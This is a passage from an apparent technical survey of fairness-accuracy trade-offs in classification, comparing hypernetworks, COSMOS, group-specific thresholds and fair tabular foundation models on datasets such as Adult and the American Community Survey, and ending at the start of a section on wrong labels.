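### Results on Adult, Default and Bank

The fairness experiments had three objectives: a classification loss, a loss for the gap in false positive rates, and a loss for the gap in false negative rates. Both fairness losses come from *Penalizing Unfairness in Binary Classification* (Bechavod and Ligett, 2017). The false positive loss is the absolute or squared difference between the two groups' average raw outputs, calculated over people whose true label is negative. The false negative loss is the same calculation for people whose true label is positive. Like the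 covariance surrogate, these losses can reach zero while the groups' error rates still differ.

Navon and colleagues do not name the sensitive attribute in the paper or its appendix. Gender is a reasonable guess for Adult and Default, because Bechavod and Ligett used it on both. But Bechavod and Ligett did not test Bank, and that dataset doesn't record sex, so readers can't tell which groups the fairness measure compares in the Bank front.

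The classifier was a small network with hidden layers of 40 and 20 units. The rival methods trained ten of these networks, one for each preference vector. They included linear weights, EPO and Pareto MTL, which divides the space of losses into cones and trains a network for each. The table gives the hypervolumes, with a reference point of 1 on every loss, and the training time on Adult.

| Method | Adult | Default | Bank | Minutes on Adult |
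|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear weights, 10 networks | 0.628 | 0.522 | 0.704 | 9.0 |
| Pareto MTL, 10 networks | 0.614 | 0.548 | 0.638 | 26.6 |
| EPO, 10 networks | 0.608 | 0.537 | 0.713 | 15.5 |
| Linear hypernetwork, 150 vectors | 0.658 | 0.551 | 0.730 | 1.1 |
| Exact-ray hypernetwork, 150 vectors | 0.648 | 0.548 | 0.748 | 1.8 |
| Linear hypernetwork, the rivals' 10 vectors | 0.624 | 0.538 | 0.695 | 1.1 |
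| Exact-ray hypernetwork, the rivals' 10 vectors | 0.631 | 0.531 | 0.717 | 1.8 |

On Adult, the linear hypernetwork scored 0.658 after 1.1 minutes of training, while the ten networks with linear weights scored 0.628 after 9 minutes. One ordinary network took 0.9 minutes, so training the hypernetwork took about as long as producing a single point on the front. Navon and colleagues also tried evolutionary algorithms, which ran for two days and did poorly.

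The hypernetworks' higher score is less impressive because Navon and colleagues evaluated them at 150 preference vectors and the rivals at ten, and adding points to a front can never lower its hypervolume. The last two rows, from the appendix, show the hypernetworks' scores at the same ten vectors. The linear hypernetwork then falls slightly behind the separately trained networks on Adult and Bank, and the exact-ray version leads by no more than 0.004 there. On Default, both hypernetworks are behind Pareto MTL. The tuning also favoured the hypernetworks. Navon and colleagues chose their settings by hypervolume on validation data, the same measure as in the table, whereas they tuned each rival on a single preference vector and picked the settings that best matched the requested ray.

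The extra 140 points give the hypernetworks some advantage, because producing them takes no further training. But the classifiers themselves are only about as good as those trained separately. Someone who wants ten classifiers gets them in roughly an eighth of the time.

How closely the network matches the requested trade-off varies by dataset. Navon and colleagues measure this with a score called uniformity, which is 1 when the weighted losses rᵢℓᵢ are all equal, as the exact-ray condition requires. The exact-ray hypernetwork scored 0.821 on Bank and 0.701 on Adult but only 0.359 on Default. EPO, which trains a network for each ray, scored only 0.533 on Default, so the hypernetwork is not the only problem. A likely cause is that many rays don't intersect the front. Equal weights, for example, require the fairness losses to be as large as the prediction loss, and on a dataset with small gaps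 no sensible classifier has fairness losses that large.

### COSMOS

A hypernetwork is much larger than the classifiers it produces because it needs one output for each classifier weight. Ruchte and Grabocka (2021), in *Scalable Pareto Front Approximation for Deep Multi-Objective Learning*, avoid this with a simpler design called COSMOS. They append the preference vector to each person's features as two extra columns and train one ordinary network on the result. The user changes the trade-off by changing those two values. On Adult, the COSMOS network has about 7,000 parameters, compared with 6,000 for a plain classifier and 716,000 for the hypernetwork.

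As with the hypernetwork, every training step uses a fresh random preference vector. Ruchte and Grabocka minimise

r·L − λ cos(r, L),

where L is the vector of losses, r·L is the familiar weighted sum, and cos(r, L) is the cosine of the angle between the preference vector and the losses. The second term penalises a wide angle. They added it because linear weights alone tend to produce a narrow front, with most preference vectors leading to nearly the same model.

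The cosine is largest when the losses are proportional to the weights, so the angle term favors a larger fairness loss when fairness has a heavier weight. The weighted sum has the opposite effect. On image data, where λ was as high as 8, the angle term spread the front out considerably. On the tabular datasets, Ruchte and Grabocka set λ to 0.01, so the weighted sum dominates, and they found that the angle term mattered less. COSMOS on Adult is therefore close to linear weighting with the weights as an input.

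They compared it with both hypernetworks and Pareto MTL, using sex as the sensitive attribute and two objectives: log-loss and a tanh surrogate for the equal opportunity gap. They did not test on the Bank dataset. The reference point was 2 on both losses, and each figure is the average of five runs.

| Method | Adult | Default | Seconds on Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| COSMOS | 3.34 | 3.12 | 31 |
| Linear hypernetwork | 3.34 | 3.12 | 23 |
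| Exact-ray hypernetwork | 3.34 | 3.11 | 59 |
| Pareto MTL | 2.90 | 3.10 | 539 |

The three methods that train a single network tie on Adult, and on Default they are within 0.01 of one another, which is no more than the spread between runs. COSMOS isn't the fastest, because a hypernetwork for such a small classifier is still small. Its advantage is with large models. On a dataset of face photographs, with a network of 18 million parameters, COSMOS took only 7% longer to train than a network with one objective, but few lenders need a network that large to score loan applications.

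### What a hypervolume score leaves out

A tie at 3.34 could mean that three methods found equally good fronts, or that the score is too coarse to separate them. We can check by scoring a useless model, such as a constant classifier, which Ruchte and Grabocka note is perfectly fair. On Adult, where about 25% of people have a high income, this classifier would predict a 25% chance of high income for everyone. Its log-loss is 0.56 and its fairness losses are zero, so with a reference point of 2 its hypervolume is (2 − 0.56) × 2 = 2.88. The next table repeats the calculation for the other datasets, assuming that the classification loss is ordinary log-loss throughout.

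| Dataset | Reference point | Constant prediction | Best learned front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1, 1, 1 | 0.44 | 0.658 |
| Default | 1, 1, 1 | 0.47 | 0.551 |
| Bank | 1, 1, 1 | 0.65 | 0.748 |
| Adult | 2, 2 | 2.88 | 3.34 |
| Default | 2, 2 | 2.94 | 3.12 |

In the COSMOS comparison, a constant model, which makes the same prediction for everyone, gets 86% of the best score on Adult and 94% on Default. Pareto MTL scores 2.90 on Adult after nine minutes of training, barely more than the constant model. On Bank, with the other reference point, Pareto MTL's ten networks do no better than the constant model.

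The learned fronts also have little room to score higher. In their appendix, Ruchte and Grabocka give a score of 3.36 on Adult and 3.12 on Default for networks trained on one objective at a time. These figures appear to combine the lowest log-loss of one network with the perfect fairness of another. No single network reaches both, so Ruchte and Grabocka leave the figures out of their main comparison. If this reading is right, the figures are close to the maximum possible scores, and the learned fronts come within 0.02 of the figure on Adult and match it to two decimals on Default. Either fairness required almost no loss of accuracy on Default, or the score can't measure that loss.

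The choice of reference point can change which model scores higher. On Adult, a useful classifier might have an error of 16% and a gap of 10 points, while a constant prediction has an error of 25% and no gap. With the reference point at 100% on both axes, the classifier scores 0.84 × 0.90 = 0.756 and the constant prediction scores 0.750. With the reference point at an error of 50% and a gap of 20 points, the classifier scores 0.034 and the constant prediction scores 0.050.

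Extreme points have a similar effect on whole fronts. Suppose the useful classifier is the only model on a front and the reference point is again 100% on both axes. Adding the constant prediction raises the hypervolume by 0.075, while making the useful classifier one percentage point more accurate raises it by 0.009. A researcher who tunes a method for hypervolume therefore has good reason to extend the front to its ends before improving the middle, even though nobody would deploy the models at the ends. The lopsided Dirichlet draws also shift the emphasis toward the ends.

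Even if the hypervolume scores were perfectly comparable, a lender could not use them to work out how much accuracy it would lose for each point of parity gained. Both comparisons compute hypervolume on losses, and neither accuracy nor gaps in error rates can be calculated from those losses. The linear hypernetwork, for example, scored 0.658 on Adult. A single classifier would get the same score with a log-loss of 0.342 and no measured unfairness, or with a log-loss of 0.32 and fairness losses of about 0.016 each. The paper's charts don't show accuracy or error-rate gaps either, because they also plot the classification loss against the fairness losses.

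Bechavod and Ligett were more careful on this point. They trained models with a range of weights on the surrogate penalties, but then chose among them by actual errors and actual gaps in error rates, and reported both on held-out data. On datasets from criminal justice, credit, lending and college admissions, they found that fairness often required almost no loss of accuracy. The same could be done with a hypernetwork by generating 150 classifiers, measuring each one's accuracy and gap on new data, and plotting those measurements.

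### A trade-off adjustable through its thresholds

A more recent method lets users set the level of parity directly. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, give the example of a company that tunes a model to current guidelines but has to meet stricter ones months later, when retraining may be too expensive. Post-processing with group-specific thresholds avoids retraining, but in their view it often loses more accuracy than methods that build fairness into the training. They try to combine the benefits of both approaches by training a network to work well with thresholds applied later.

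The method starts from the known form of the most accurate classifier for a given limit δ on the demographic parity gap. This classifier accepts people in group 1 whose score is above ½ + t/(2p₁) and people in group 0 whose score is above ½ − t/(2p₀), where p₁ and p₀ are the groups' shares of the population. Changing t moves the two cut-offs in opposite directions, and a quick search finds the smallest shift that keeps the gap within δ. In the worked example with two groups of 100 loan applicants, t = 0.1 gives cut-offs of 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B. This matches the point where the lender reached parity by accepting group B's 0.4 bin.

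Sakata and Fukuchi then ask how much accuracy comes back when the limit is relaxed from zero to δ. They prove that

accuracy(δ) = accuracy(0) + E[ |2η − 1|, for people whose decision changes ],

where η is a person's score, E is the average over the population, and everyone whose decision stays the same counts as zero. A person with a score of 0.4 contributes 0.2, the same figure as in the worked example. The contribution is largest for people whose scores are near the fairest cut-off, the one that gives a gap of zero, because that cut-off is farthest from one half. If many scores are concentrated there, a small relaxation of the limit recovers a lot of accuracy.

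Guidance to Fairest-Boundary (GFB) reshapes the scores accordingly. It splits a network into two parts. The last layers learn to predict the label as well as they can from the earlier layers' output. The earlier layers minimise a mixture of prediction loss and a distance penalty. The penalty applies to people whose scores lie between one half and the fairest cut-off, and it grows with their distance from that cut-off. Without the prediction loss, training could increase the accuracy recovered simply by making the zero-gap model worse.

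After training, GFB changes only the cut-offs. On Adult, training took 107 seconds and finding new cut-offs took 0.016 seconds. Sakata and Fukuchi compared GFB with four other methods at ten trade-offs each, using gender as the sensitive attribute on Adult and race on COMPAS. FairBayes applies the same kind of cut-offs to an ordinarily trained model. YOTO ("You Only Train Once"), which is related to COSMOS and the hypernetworks, trains a single network that takes the fairness weight as an input. EPO and FairBiNN, which assigns some layers of a network to accuracy and others to fairness, need a new training run for every trade-off.

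| Method | Training runs for ten trade-offs | Hypervolume, Adult | Inverted hypervolume, Adult | Hypervolume, COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFB | 1 | 0.801 | 0.251 | 0.816 |
| FairBayes | 1 | 0.785 | 0.253 | 0.760 |
| FairBiNN | 10 | 0.755 | 0.351 | 0.841 |
| EPO | 10 | 0.724 | 0.480 | 0.819 |
| YOTO | 1 | 0.649 | 0.431 | 0.644 |

These hypervolumes are better founded than the earlier ones because they use actual accuracy and the actual demographic parity gap. Sakata and Fukuchi also varied the reference point widely, and the ranking on Adult stayed the same. But they first rescaled both axes to the range between the best and worst values across the five methods, so the scores depend on which methods were compared, and a lender can't convert them into percentage points.

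Inverted hypervolume, for which lower is better, accounts for dominated models, which ordinary hypervolume ignores. Ignoring them is reasonable when a method produces a set of separate models, since the user can delete the dominated ones, but a user adjusting a single network may choose a setting that produces one. The inverted score measures how far a method's dominated models lie from the ideal corner of high accuracy and no fairness gap. EPO and YOTO scored badly on it on Adult, which suggests that some of their settings gave poor models.

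GFB beats the plain thresholds of FairBayes on Adult by only 0.016 in hypervolume, while each method's score varied by about 0.04 from run to run. GFB won most of the five runs by 0.02 or more, but FairBayes must have won at least one by a clear margin to bring the average down to 0.016. GFB's plotted curve is also no better than FairBayes's on Adult, although it is better on the other three datasets. GFB applies to fewer problems than the hypernetworks do. It handles only two groups and two outcomes, and Sakata and Fukuchi have not yet extended it to equalized odds.

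YOTO's low scores are some evidence against feeding the trade-off into a network, but they are not decisive. Sakata and Fukuchi selected the final GFB and FairBayes models by hypervolume on validation data, which is the measure in the table, and the YOTO and EPO models by their losses, so the tuning again favoured GFB and FairBayes. Even so, an ordinary model with two adjustable cut-offs came second on Adult, ahead of all three methods that built fairness into the training, and its gap to first place was well within the variation between runs.

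## The case for group thresholds on one accurate score

Some researchers advise a lender to train the most accurate score it can, without any fairness constraint, and then set a separate cut-off for each group. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that none of the methods they could test equalises error rates better than this approach. If they are right, a Pareto front is the set of cut-off pairs that no other pair dominates, and special fairness training adds little.

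The theory behind this view assumes that the score equals each person's true probability of the positive outcome. Trained scores only approximate that probability, so the view also needs evidence that the approximation is good enough on real data.

### Why a score and a group are enough

Hardt and colleagues proved that any classifier, however complicated, can be replaced by a procedure that uses only an applicant's score r and group g, without changing the expected selection rate, error rates or accuracy in each group. For each applicant, the procedure picks a random person with the same score and group, and gives the applicant the decision the classifier would have made about that person. This works because both people have the same probability of repaying. A lender therefore loses nothing by basing its decisions on the score and group alone, whichever of the three gaps it wants to limit.

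They also bound the loss from an imperfect score. The bound depends on d, the largest difference, across all cut-offs, groups and true outcomes, between the share of people above the cut-off under the imperfect score and the share above it under the true probabilities. The best equalized odds classifier built on the imperfect score has an expected loss at most 2√2 × d above that of the best possible one. If d is one percentage point, the lender could lose up to 2.8 points of accuracy. Near-parity on Adult lowered accuracy by only about 1.5 points in Liu and Vicente's experiment, though for a different fairness measure, so the bound is too loose to show that thresholds are good enough in practice.

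The proof leaves the form of the best rule open. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, worked it out for judges who decide whom to detain before trial. Write p(x) for the probability that a defendant with features x would commit a violent crime if released, c for the cost of detaining one person, measured in crimes prevented, and d(x) for the decision, which is 1 for detention and 0 for release. The benefit of a rule is

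E[ d(x) × (p(x) − c) ].

Without a fairness constraint, the best rule detains everyone whose risk p(x) is at least c, whatever their race. Demographic parity requires detaining the same share of every group, and the best way to do that is to detain the riskiest people in each group, which means one cut-off per group. Requiring equal false positive rates also leads to one cut-off per group, at different values. Corbett-Davies and colleagues don't present these rules as a recommendation. They point out that a single cut-off holds everyone to the same standard, which is one understanding of equality, and that group-specific cut-offs give this up.

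These results apply to exact parity. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) covers approximate parity, where the demographic parity gap only has to stay below a chosen limit.

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, considered a decision-maker who doesn't know which group a person belongs to. Let p(x) now be the probability of the positive outcome, and let q(x) be the probability that a person with features x belongs to group A. With a penalty on the demographic parity gap, the best rule accepts the person if

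p(x) > c + λ × (q(x) − k),

where c is the ordinary cut-off, λ sets the size of the penalty and k is a constant. In the worked example with two groups of 100 loan applicants, parity takes cut-offs of 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B, which corresponds to c = 0.5, λ = 0.2 and k = 0.5. With the same penalty, an applicant who has an 80% chance of belonging to B would face a cut-off of 0.44. The worse the features predict the group, the closer together the cut-offs are, and the larger the penalty needed to close a given gap.

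*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends this to several sensitive attributes. It also proves that a lender can reach the same classifier during training by weighting each person's errors differently. In theory, then, fairness training and post-processing have the same target and differ only in how close they get to it.

### The exchange argument

Wilms and Heitz generalised these results to every point on the front and to a wide class of fairness measures. They did so by proving that swapping people within a group improves any other rule.

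Suppose the lender in the worked example needs 60 acceptances in group B to match group A. It accepts all 10 people in B's 0.9 bin, 10 of the 20 in the 0.7 bin, all 30 in the 0.4 bin and 10 from the 0.1 bin. It could instead refuse the 10 from the 0.1 bin and accept the other 10 from the 0.7 bin. B's selection rate would stay at 60%, so the gap would stay at zero. Each refusal adds 0.8 to the expected number of correct decisions and each new acceptance adds 0.4. The 10 swaps add 12 in total, which raises accuracy from 68.5% to 74.5%.

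The lender can make a swap like this whenever it accepts someone with a lower score than someone it refuses in the same group. The only rules that such swaps can't improve are those that, in each group, accept everyone above a cut-off and nobody below it, with a lottery for people in the bin where the cut-off falls. Continuous scores make the lottery unnecessary.

For other fairness measures, the swap uses a different ratio of people. To keep the equal opportunity gap fixed, the lender must keep the expected number of accepted repayers fixed. Seven people with a score of 0.4 include 2.8 expected repayers, as do four people with a score of 0.7. Refusing the seven and accepting the four leaves the true positive rate unchanged and adds three correct decisions.

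Since a swap in one group doesn't affect the other, every point on the front has a cut-off in each group. Some cut-off pairs are dominated, however, such as the one in the worked example that accepts B's top two bins and only A's top bin. Wilms and Heitz therefore find the front by trying a fine grid of cut-off pairs and discarding the dominated ones. They only need to know how the true probabilities are distributed in each group, which is why eight bin counts were enough to draw the front in the example.

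The theorem allows more kinds of rules than the example suggests, because for some fairness measures the best rule can accept people below a cut-off and refuse those above it. It applies only to measures built from a single rate per group, which excludes equalized odds because that measure compares two rates per group.

### Equalized odds and the lottery

Each cut-off gives a group one true positive rate and one false positive rate. Plotting these pairs for every cut-off gives the group's ROC curve, and equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point. If their curves don't cross at a useful point, no pair of fixed cut-offs can satisfy equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues solve this by choosing at random between two cut-offs for some groups, which makes every point under a group's curve available. The lender is then limited to points under both curves, so at any false positive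 rate, its true positive rate can be no higher than the best it can reach for the group it predicts worse there. They count this as an advantage because it gives the lender a reason to collect better data on that group.

In the worked example, with straight lines joining the points, the two curves cross five times between their ends, and the third crossing gives the most accurate equalized odds policy. The lender accepts the top bin in A and about 17 of the 30 people in A's 0.7 bin, chosen at random. In B it accepts the top two bins and about 8 of the 30 people in the 0.4 bin. Each group then has a true positive rate of 67% and a false positive rate of 19%. Accuracy is 74.1%, which is 3.4 points below that of the most accurate policy. About 13 people in A, each with a 70% chance of repaying, lose their loans through the random selection. A lender who tolerates a gap of 8 points can reach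 at least 76% accuracy by using the halfway policy described earlier.

Exact equality therefore lowers accuracy more than near-equality does. Software packages usually apply post-processing at exact equality, whereas most methods that build fairness into training leave some gap between groups, so published comparisons of the two can make post-processing look worse than it is.

### Unprocessing

Cruz and Hardt set out to remove that bias and one other. The other arises because researchers often start from different underlying models, so a fairness method may win only because its model was already better at prediction. To separate the two effects, Cruz and Hardt take a fairness-trained model, keep its scores, and reset the group cut-offs to the values that give the highest accuracy. They call this unprocessing. If fairness training had produced the 74.5% parity policy in the worked example,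 unprocessing would move the cut-offs back to one half and recover the 77.5% policy. This gives every fairness-trained model an unconstrained counterpart, whose accuracy they can compare with that of any other.

They tested 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method:

| Fairness method | Paired with | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gradient boosting, random forest, neural network, logistic regression | 4 |
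| Correlation remover, which alters the data before training | All four | 4 |
| Learned fair representations, which also alter the data | All four | 4 |
| Exponentiated gradient, the reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues | All four | 4 |
| Grid search, a simpler version of the same method | All except the neural network | 3 |
| FairGBM, which adds fairness constraints to gradient boosting | Gradient boosting | 1 |

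The main data came from the American Community Survey, a large US census survey with between 0.6 and 2.3 million records for each of five prediction tasks. One of these, ACS Income, is a modern and much larger version of Adult. The fairness measure was the equalized odds gap, taken as the largest difference between any two of four racial groups. For each task, the procedure was:

1. Train 50 models of each combination with randomly chosen settings, for a total of 1,000 models.
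2. Unprocess all of them on validation data and pick the single most accurate, ignoring fairness.
3. For every limit on the gap, in steps of one percentage point, find the most accurate group-specific thresholds for that one model on the validation data.
4. Compare the results with the original 1,000 models on new test data.

On all five tasks, the single post-processed model matched or dominated all the others, within 95% confidence intervals. The result held when Cruz and Hardt repeated the experiment with only the two largest racial groups, and again with three groups on a survey of medical spending, which brought the total to 11,000 models.

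The model they picked was not always one that had ignored fairness:

| Task | Source of the most accurate score |
|---|---|
| Income | Gradient boosting alone |
| Public health insurance | Gradient boosting alone |
| Commuting time | Gradient boosting with correlation remover |
| Employment | Gradient boosting with correlation remover |
| Change of address | Gradient boosting with grid search |

On three of the five tasks, the best score came from a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt argue that the method must have found a more accurate score, since otherwise unprocessing it would not give an accurate model. Chance is a simpler explanation, because only 50 of the 300 models based on gradient boosting had no fairness method. If all 300 were equally good, gradient boosting alone would win about one task in six. On ACS Income, the fairness-trained models overlapped with the ordinary ones after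 unprocessing, which also suggests that their scores were interchangeable. The experiment therefore supports choosing the most accurate score and then setting thresholds. It gives no reason to exclude fairness-trained models from the search, except that some are slow to train. Exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long as plain gradient boosting.

Thresholds also gave better control over the gap between groups. Models with fairness training had widely varying gaps, while thresholds could be set in seconds to meet a particular limit.

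The evidence for the headline result is weaker in some places. The confidence intervals were wide on the medical survey, which has 49,075 records, and Cruz and Hardt acknowledge that scores learned from smaller datasets may be further from the true probabilities. With only two racial groups, the most accurate models for employment and change of address had gaps below one point, so there was almost nothing to correct. The comparison covered only methods with ready-made software, which left out PF-SMG, the hypernetworks and COSMOS.

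### Thresholds against PF-SMG on Adult

Wilms and Heitz made one of the missing comparisons, between group thresholds and PF-SMG. They trained an ordinary logistic regression on 5,000 people from Adult, without sex as an input. They then combined 100 cut-offs for women with 100 for men, measured all 10,000 pairs on the other 40,222 people, and kept those that no other pair dominated. They ran PF-SMG on the same split, using Liu and Vicente's own code and settings. The threshold front clearly dominated the PF-SMG front.

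The comparison favoured the thresholds in two ways. Wilms and Heitz selected each pair of thresholds on the test set, while PF-SMG selected its models on the training data. This probably inflated the result very little, because each pair is only two numbers and the test set contains many people. The larger advantage is that the thresholds use each person's sex, which PF-SMG does not receive as an input.

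Wilms and Heitz reply that the thresholds also beat PF-SMG at the most accurate end of the front. There the best cut-off is one half for both sexes, so knowing a person's sex shouldn't help, and PF-SMG must be losing accuracy for some other reason. This argument is convincing for that end, but we still don't know how much of the difference at smaller gaps comes from using sex. A fairer test would have used Menon and Williamson's person-by-person cut-offs, with sex estimated from the other columns.

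They also sorted people into 25 bins by the logistic regression's score and calculated the share of women and of men that PF-SMG selected in each bin. For its most accurate model, the shares rose around a score of one half for both sexes. For a model with a gap of 5 points, the shares rose at lower scores for women and at higher scores for men, much as the best pair of cut-offs would require. Menon and Williamson's formula predicts this pattern, and PF-SMG could infer many people's sex from the relationship column.

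PF-SMG's shares rose gradually instead of jumping from 0 to 1. Wilms and Heitz read this as a blurred version of the best rule, which would explain the lower accuracy. Some blurring would appear anyway, because two models never rank everyone in the same order, so a sharp cut-off on one score looks gradual when plotted against the other. Wilms and Heitz call the match with group-specific thresholds anecdotal, since it comes from one algorithm on one dataset.

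If this holds more widely, it changes the case for fairness training. A lender that may not use sex in its decisions can't apply separate cut-offs for men and women, and Cruz and Hardt's experiment is of little help to it, because applying their thresholds requires knowing each person's race. A fairness-trained model can approximate group-specific thresholds without using sex as an input, though the law may treat the two the same way. The approximation reduces accuracy, because a woman whose features resemble those of most men faces the higher cut-off.

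### Counterexamples

In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) constructed cases in which correcting a model after training is much worse than making it fair from the start. In one, the most accurate classifier simply predicts the group.

For example, suppose that half of all people have the positive outcome, that group membership matches the outcome for 90% of people, and that another feature, X, independently matches it for 80%. Group membership is the better guide when the two disagree, so the most accurate classifier ignores X. Someone who has only that classifier's yes-or-no predictions can equalise the error rates only by treating everyone alike, which gives 50% accuracy. But a classifier that used only X would satisfy equalized odds exactly and be right 80% of the time.

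The problem here is caused by discarding the score. In the group with mostly positive outcomes, the true probability of a positive outcome is 97% for people with X = 1 and 69% for people with X = 0. In the other group, the probabilities are 31% and 3%. A cut-off of 80% in the first group and 20% in the second accepts exactly the people with X = 1, so group-specific thresholds on the full score recover the fair classifier. This counterexample is a good reason to store probabilities as well as decisions, but a weak argument against thresholds.

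Another case from Woodworth and colleagues is harder to answer. If the family of models is restricted, for instance to linear ones, the best score within it may be a poor starting point for group thresholds, even when training uses a loss suited to estimating probabilities. A lender with few records or a very simple model could be in this position. Cruz and Hardt saw no example among their 11,000 models, but most of those were trained on hundreds of thousands of records. The small COMPAS dataset may be an example, since three methods with fairness training beat thresholds on an ordinary network in Sakata and Fukuchi's comparison on that dataset.

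### Parity in predictive value

Some fairness measures condition on the decision instead of the outcome. The positive predictive value is the share of accepted people who repay, and the false omission rate is the share of refused people who would have repaid. Parity in both means that an acceptance or refusal implies the same chance of repayment in every group.

Benger and Ligett (2026) point out in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* that a single cut-off generally violates this kind of parity even when the scores are perfectly accurate probabilities. The worked example has such scores. When the lender accepts the top two bins in both groups, 80% of accepted applicants in A repay, compared with 77% in B. Among refused applicants, 25% in A would have repaid, compared with 23% in B.

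Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, had already shown that group-specific thresholds are the best way to equalise either rate. Benger and Ligett give an exact method for equalising both when the score takes a limited number of values, as in the example. Their method uses thresholds, with a lottery for people exactly at the cut-off, and sometimes mixes in purely random decisions to make one group's predictions slightly less informative.

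In the example, the best solution leaves group B unchanged and accepts about five more people from A's 0.4 bin, with a little random decision-making in A. Accuracy falls only from 77.5% to 76.9%, but the lender now accepts 65 people from A and 30 from B, so the demographic parity gap grows from 30 points to 35. The lender still needs only each person's score and group, as Hardt and colleagues' proof implies for any measure of this kind. However, a simple pair of cut-offs isn't always enough, and the adjustment can go in the opposite direction from the one demographic parity requires.

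### Foundation models for tables

The advice to start from the most accurate score looks risky if the most accurate models are also the least fair. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern for tabular foundation models, a new kind of neural network trained on a very large number of tables, many of them synthetic. A user gives the model labelled examples from a new dataset, and it predicts the remaining labels without further training.

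Kenfack and colleagues tested two of these models, TabICLv2 and TabPFNv2.5, on 120 tasks from the American Community Survey, combining five prediction problems, three sensitive attributes and eight states. They compared them with standard methods, including XGBoost, a popular program for gradient boosting, and with their own model, FairTFM. FairTFM learns to predict the label while a second part of the network learns to predict the sensitive attribute. Training penalises any information that helps the second part, and a weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives averages over the 120 tasks, with gaps in percentage points.

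| Model | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 77.1% | 12.0 | 14.0 | 9.6 |
| TabPFNv2.5 | 77.0% | 12.1 | 14.5 | 9.8 |
| Random forest | 74.5% | 11.3 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| XGBoost | 74.4% | 11.6 | 14.4 | 9.7 |
| Logistic regression | 72.8% | 10.7 | 13.4 | 9.4 |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 72.9% | 7.7 | 9.8 | 6.5 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 68.8% | 5.9 | 7.2 | 2.5 |

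The two foundation models predict better than the older models and are about as unfair. They have the largest demographic parity gaps, but these exceed XGBoost's by only about half a point. The random forest is the least fair on the other two measures. TabICLv2 is 2.7 points more accurate than XGBoost and has a smaller equalized odds gap.

Kenfack and colleagues also measured these gaps before any correction, and did not apply group-specific thresholds to any of the models. They give the example of a bank that can't apply fairness constraints to a ready-made foundation model because the model's weights are fixed. Fixed weights rule out fairness training but not post-processing, because both models produce scores, and a bank that knows each person's group can set a different cut-off for each group.

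A rough calculation suggests that group thresholds on TabPFNv2.5's scores would lose less accuracy than FairTFM does. FairTFM with λ = 0.7 has a demographic parity gap 4.4 points smaller than TabPFNv2.5's and is 4.1 points less accurate. To narrow TabPFNv2.5's gap by the same amount, a lender would have to change the decisions for at most 4.4% of the smaller group, or 2.2% of all applicants. Even if every one of those decisions changed from right to wrong, accuracy would fall by only 2.2 points, sampling error aside. By the same reasoning, TabPFNv2.5 with no gap would have an accuracy of about 71%, making it more accurate than FairTFM with λ = 25, which still has a gap. The real loss should be much smaller, since the people nearest the cut-off have the outcomes that are hardest to predict.

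Part of FairTFM's lower accuracy comes from its deliberately small network rather than its fairness components. On ten of the tasks, a version of that network without those components was about as accurate as FairTFM with λ = 0.7. Kenfack and colleagues expect better trade-offs from larger networks. They also tested XGBoost with exponentiated gradient on 12 tasks from older datasets, including Adult and German Credit. On those tasks, the demographic parity gap fell from 10.0 to 6.2 points, and accuracy fell by 0.3 points.

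The study did not test group-specific thresholds, so its results do not weaken the case for them. For a lender allowed to use an applicant's sensitive attribute, the obvious next experiment is to apply such thresholds to scores from TabICLv2 or TabPFNv2.5. FairTFM is more useful to a lender that is not allowed to, since it needs the attribute only for the labelled examples, not for the applicant being scored.

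## The case that biased or missing data create the trade-off

Every accuracy figure so far compares a model's predictions with the labels in a dataset. Some researchers think the measured loss of accuracy under fairness constraints comes largely from faults in those data. They argue that if we could measure accuracy against the truth, the loss would shrink or even become a gain.

Three faults in the data could create the trade-off. The labels may be wrong for one group, the features may predict the outcome less well for one group, or the dataset may contain outcomes only for people a lender approved. A remedy for one fault can fail to fix another.

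### One set of records, three possible truths

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 people, 60 of whom are qualified for a loan. The records are correct for A but list 20 of B's qualified people as unqualified. A model that correctly identifies everyone who is qualified accepts 60 people from each group. It disagrees with the records on 20 people, so its measured accuracy is 90%, with no demographic parity gap. A model that copies the records accepts 60 people from A and 40 from B, so its measured accuracy is 100%, with a gap of 20 percentage points.

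On a Pareto front drawn from these records, parity lowers accuracy by 10 points. Measured against the true labels, however, the perfect model scores 100% and the model that copies the records scores 90%, so parity raises accuracy by 10 points.

However, the records would be the same if B had only 40 qualified people and every label were correct. The next table shows both cases and one in between. At parity, the lender accepts 60 people from B, starting with the qualified ones.

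| Qualified people in B listed as unqualified | Truly qualified in B | True accuracy of copying the records | True accuracy at parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 90% | 100% |
| 10 | 50 | 95% | 95% |
| 0 | 40 | 100% | 90% |

All three rows produce the same recorded front, so nobody can tell from the front which row applies. Parity beats copying the records only if more than half of the recorded difference is false. In the middle row, the best option is a third policy that accepts 50 people from B, with a gap of 10 points.

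Wrong labels create a trade-off only if the model's inputs help predict who was mislabelled, or if the errors outnumber the correct labels. If the 20 errors fall at random among B's 60 qualified people, each of the 60 still has a two-thirds chance of a correct label, so the most accurate model on the records accepts all of them and no trade-off appears. If the records mislabelled 40 of the 60 at random, the most accurate model would refuse everyone in B.

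### Wrong labels

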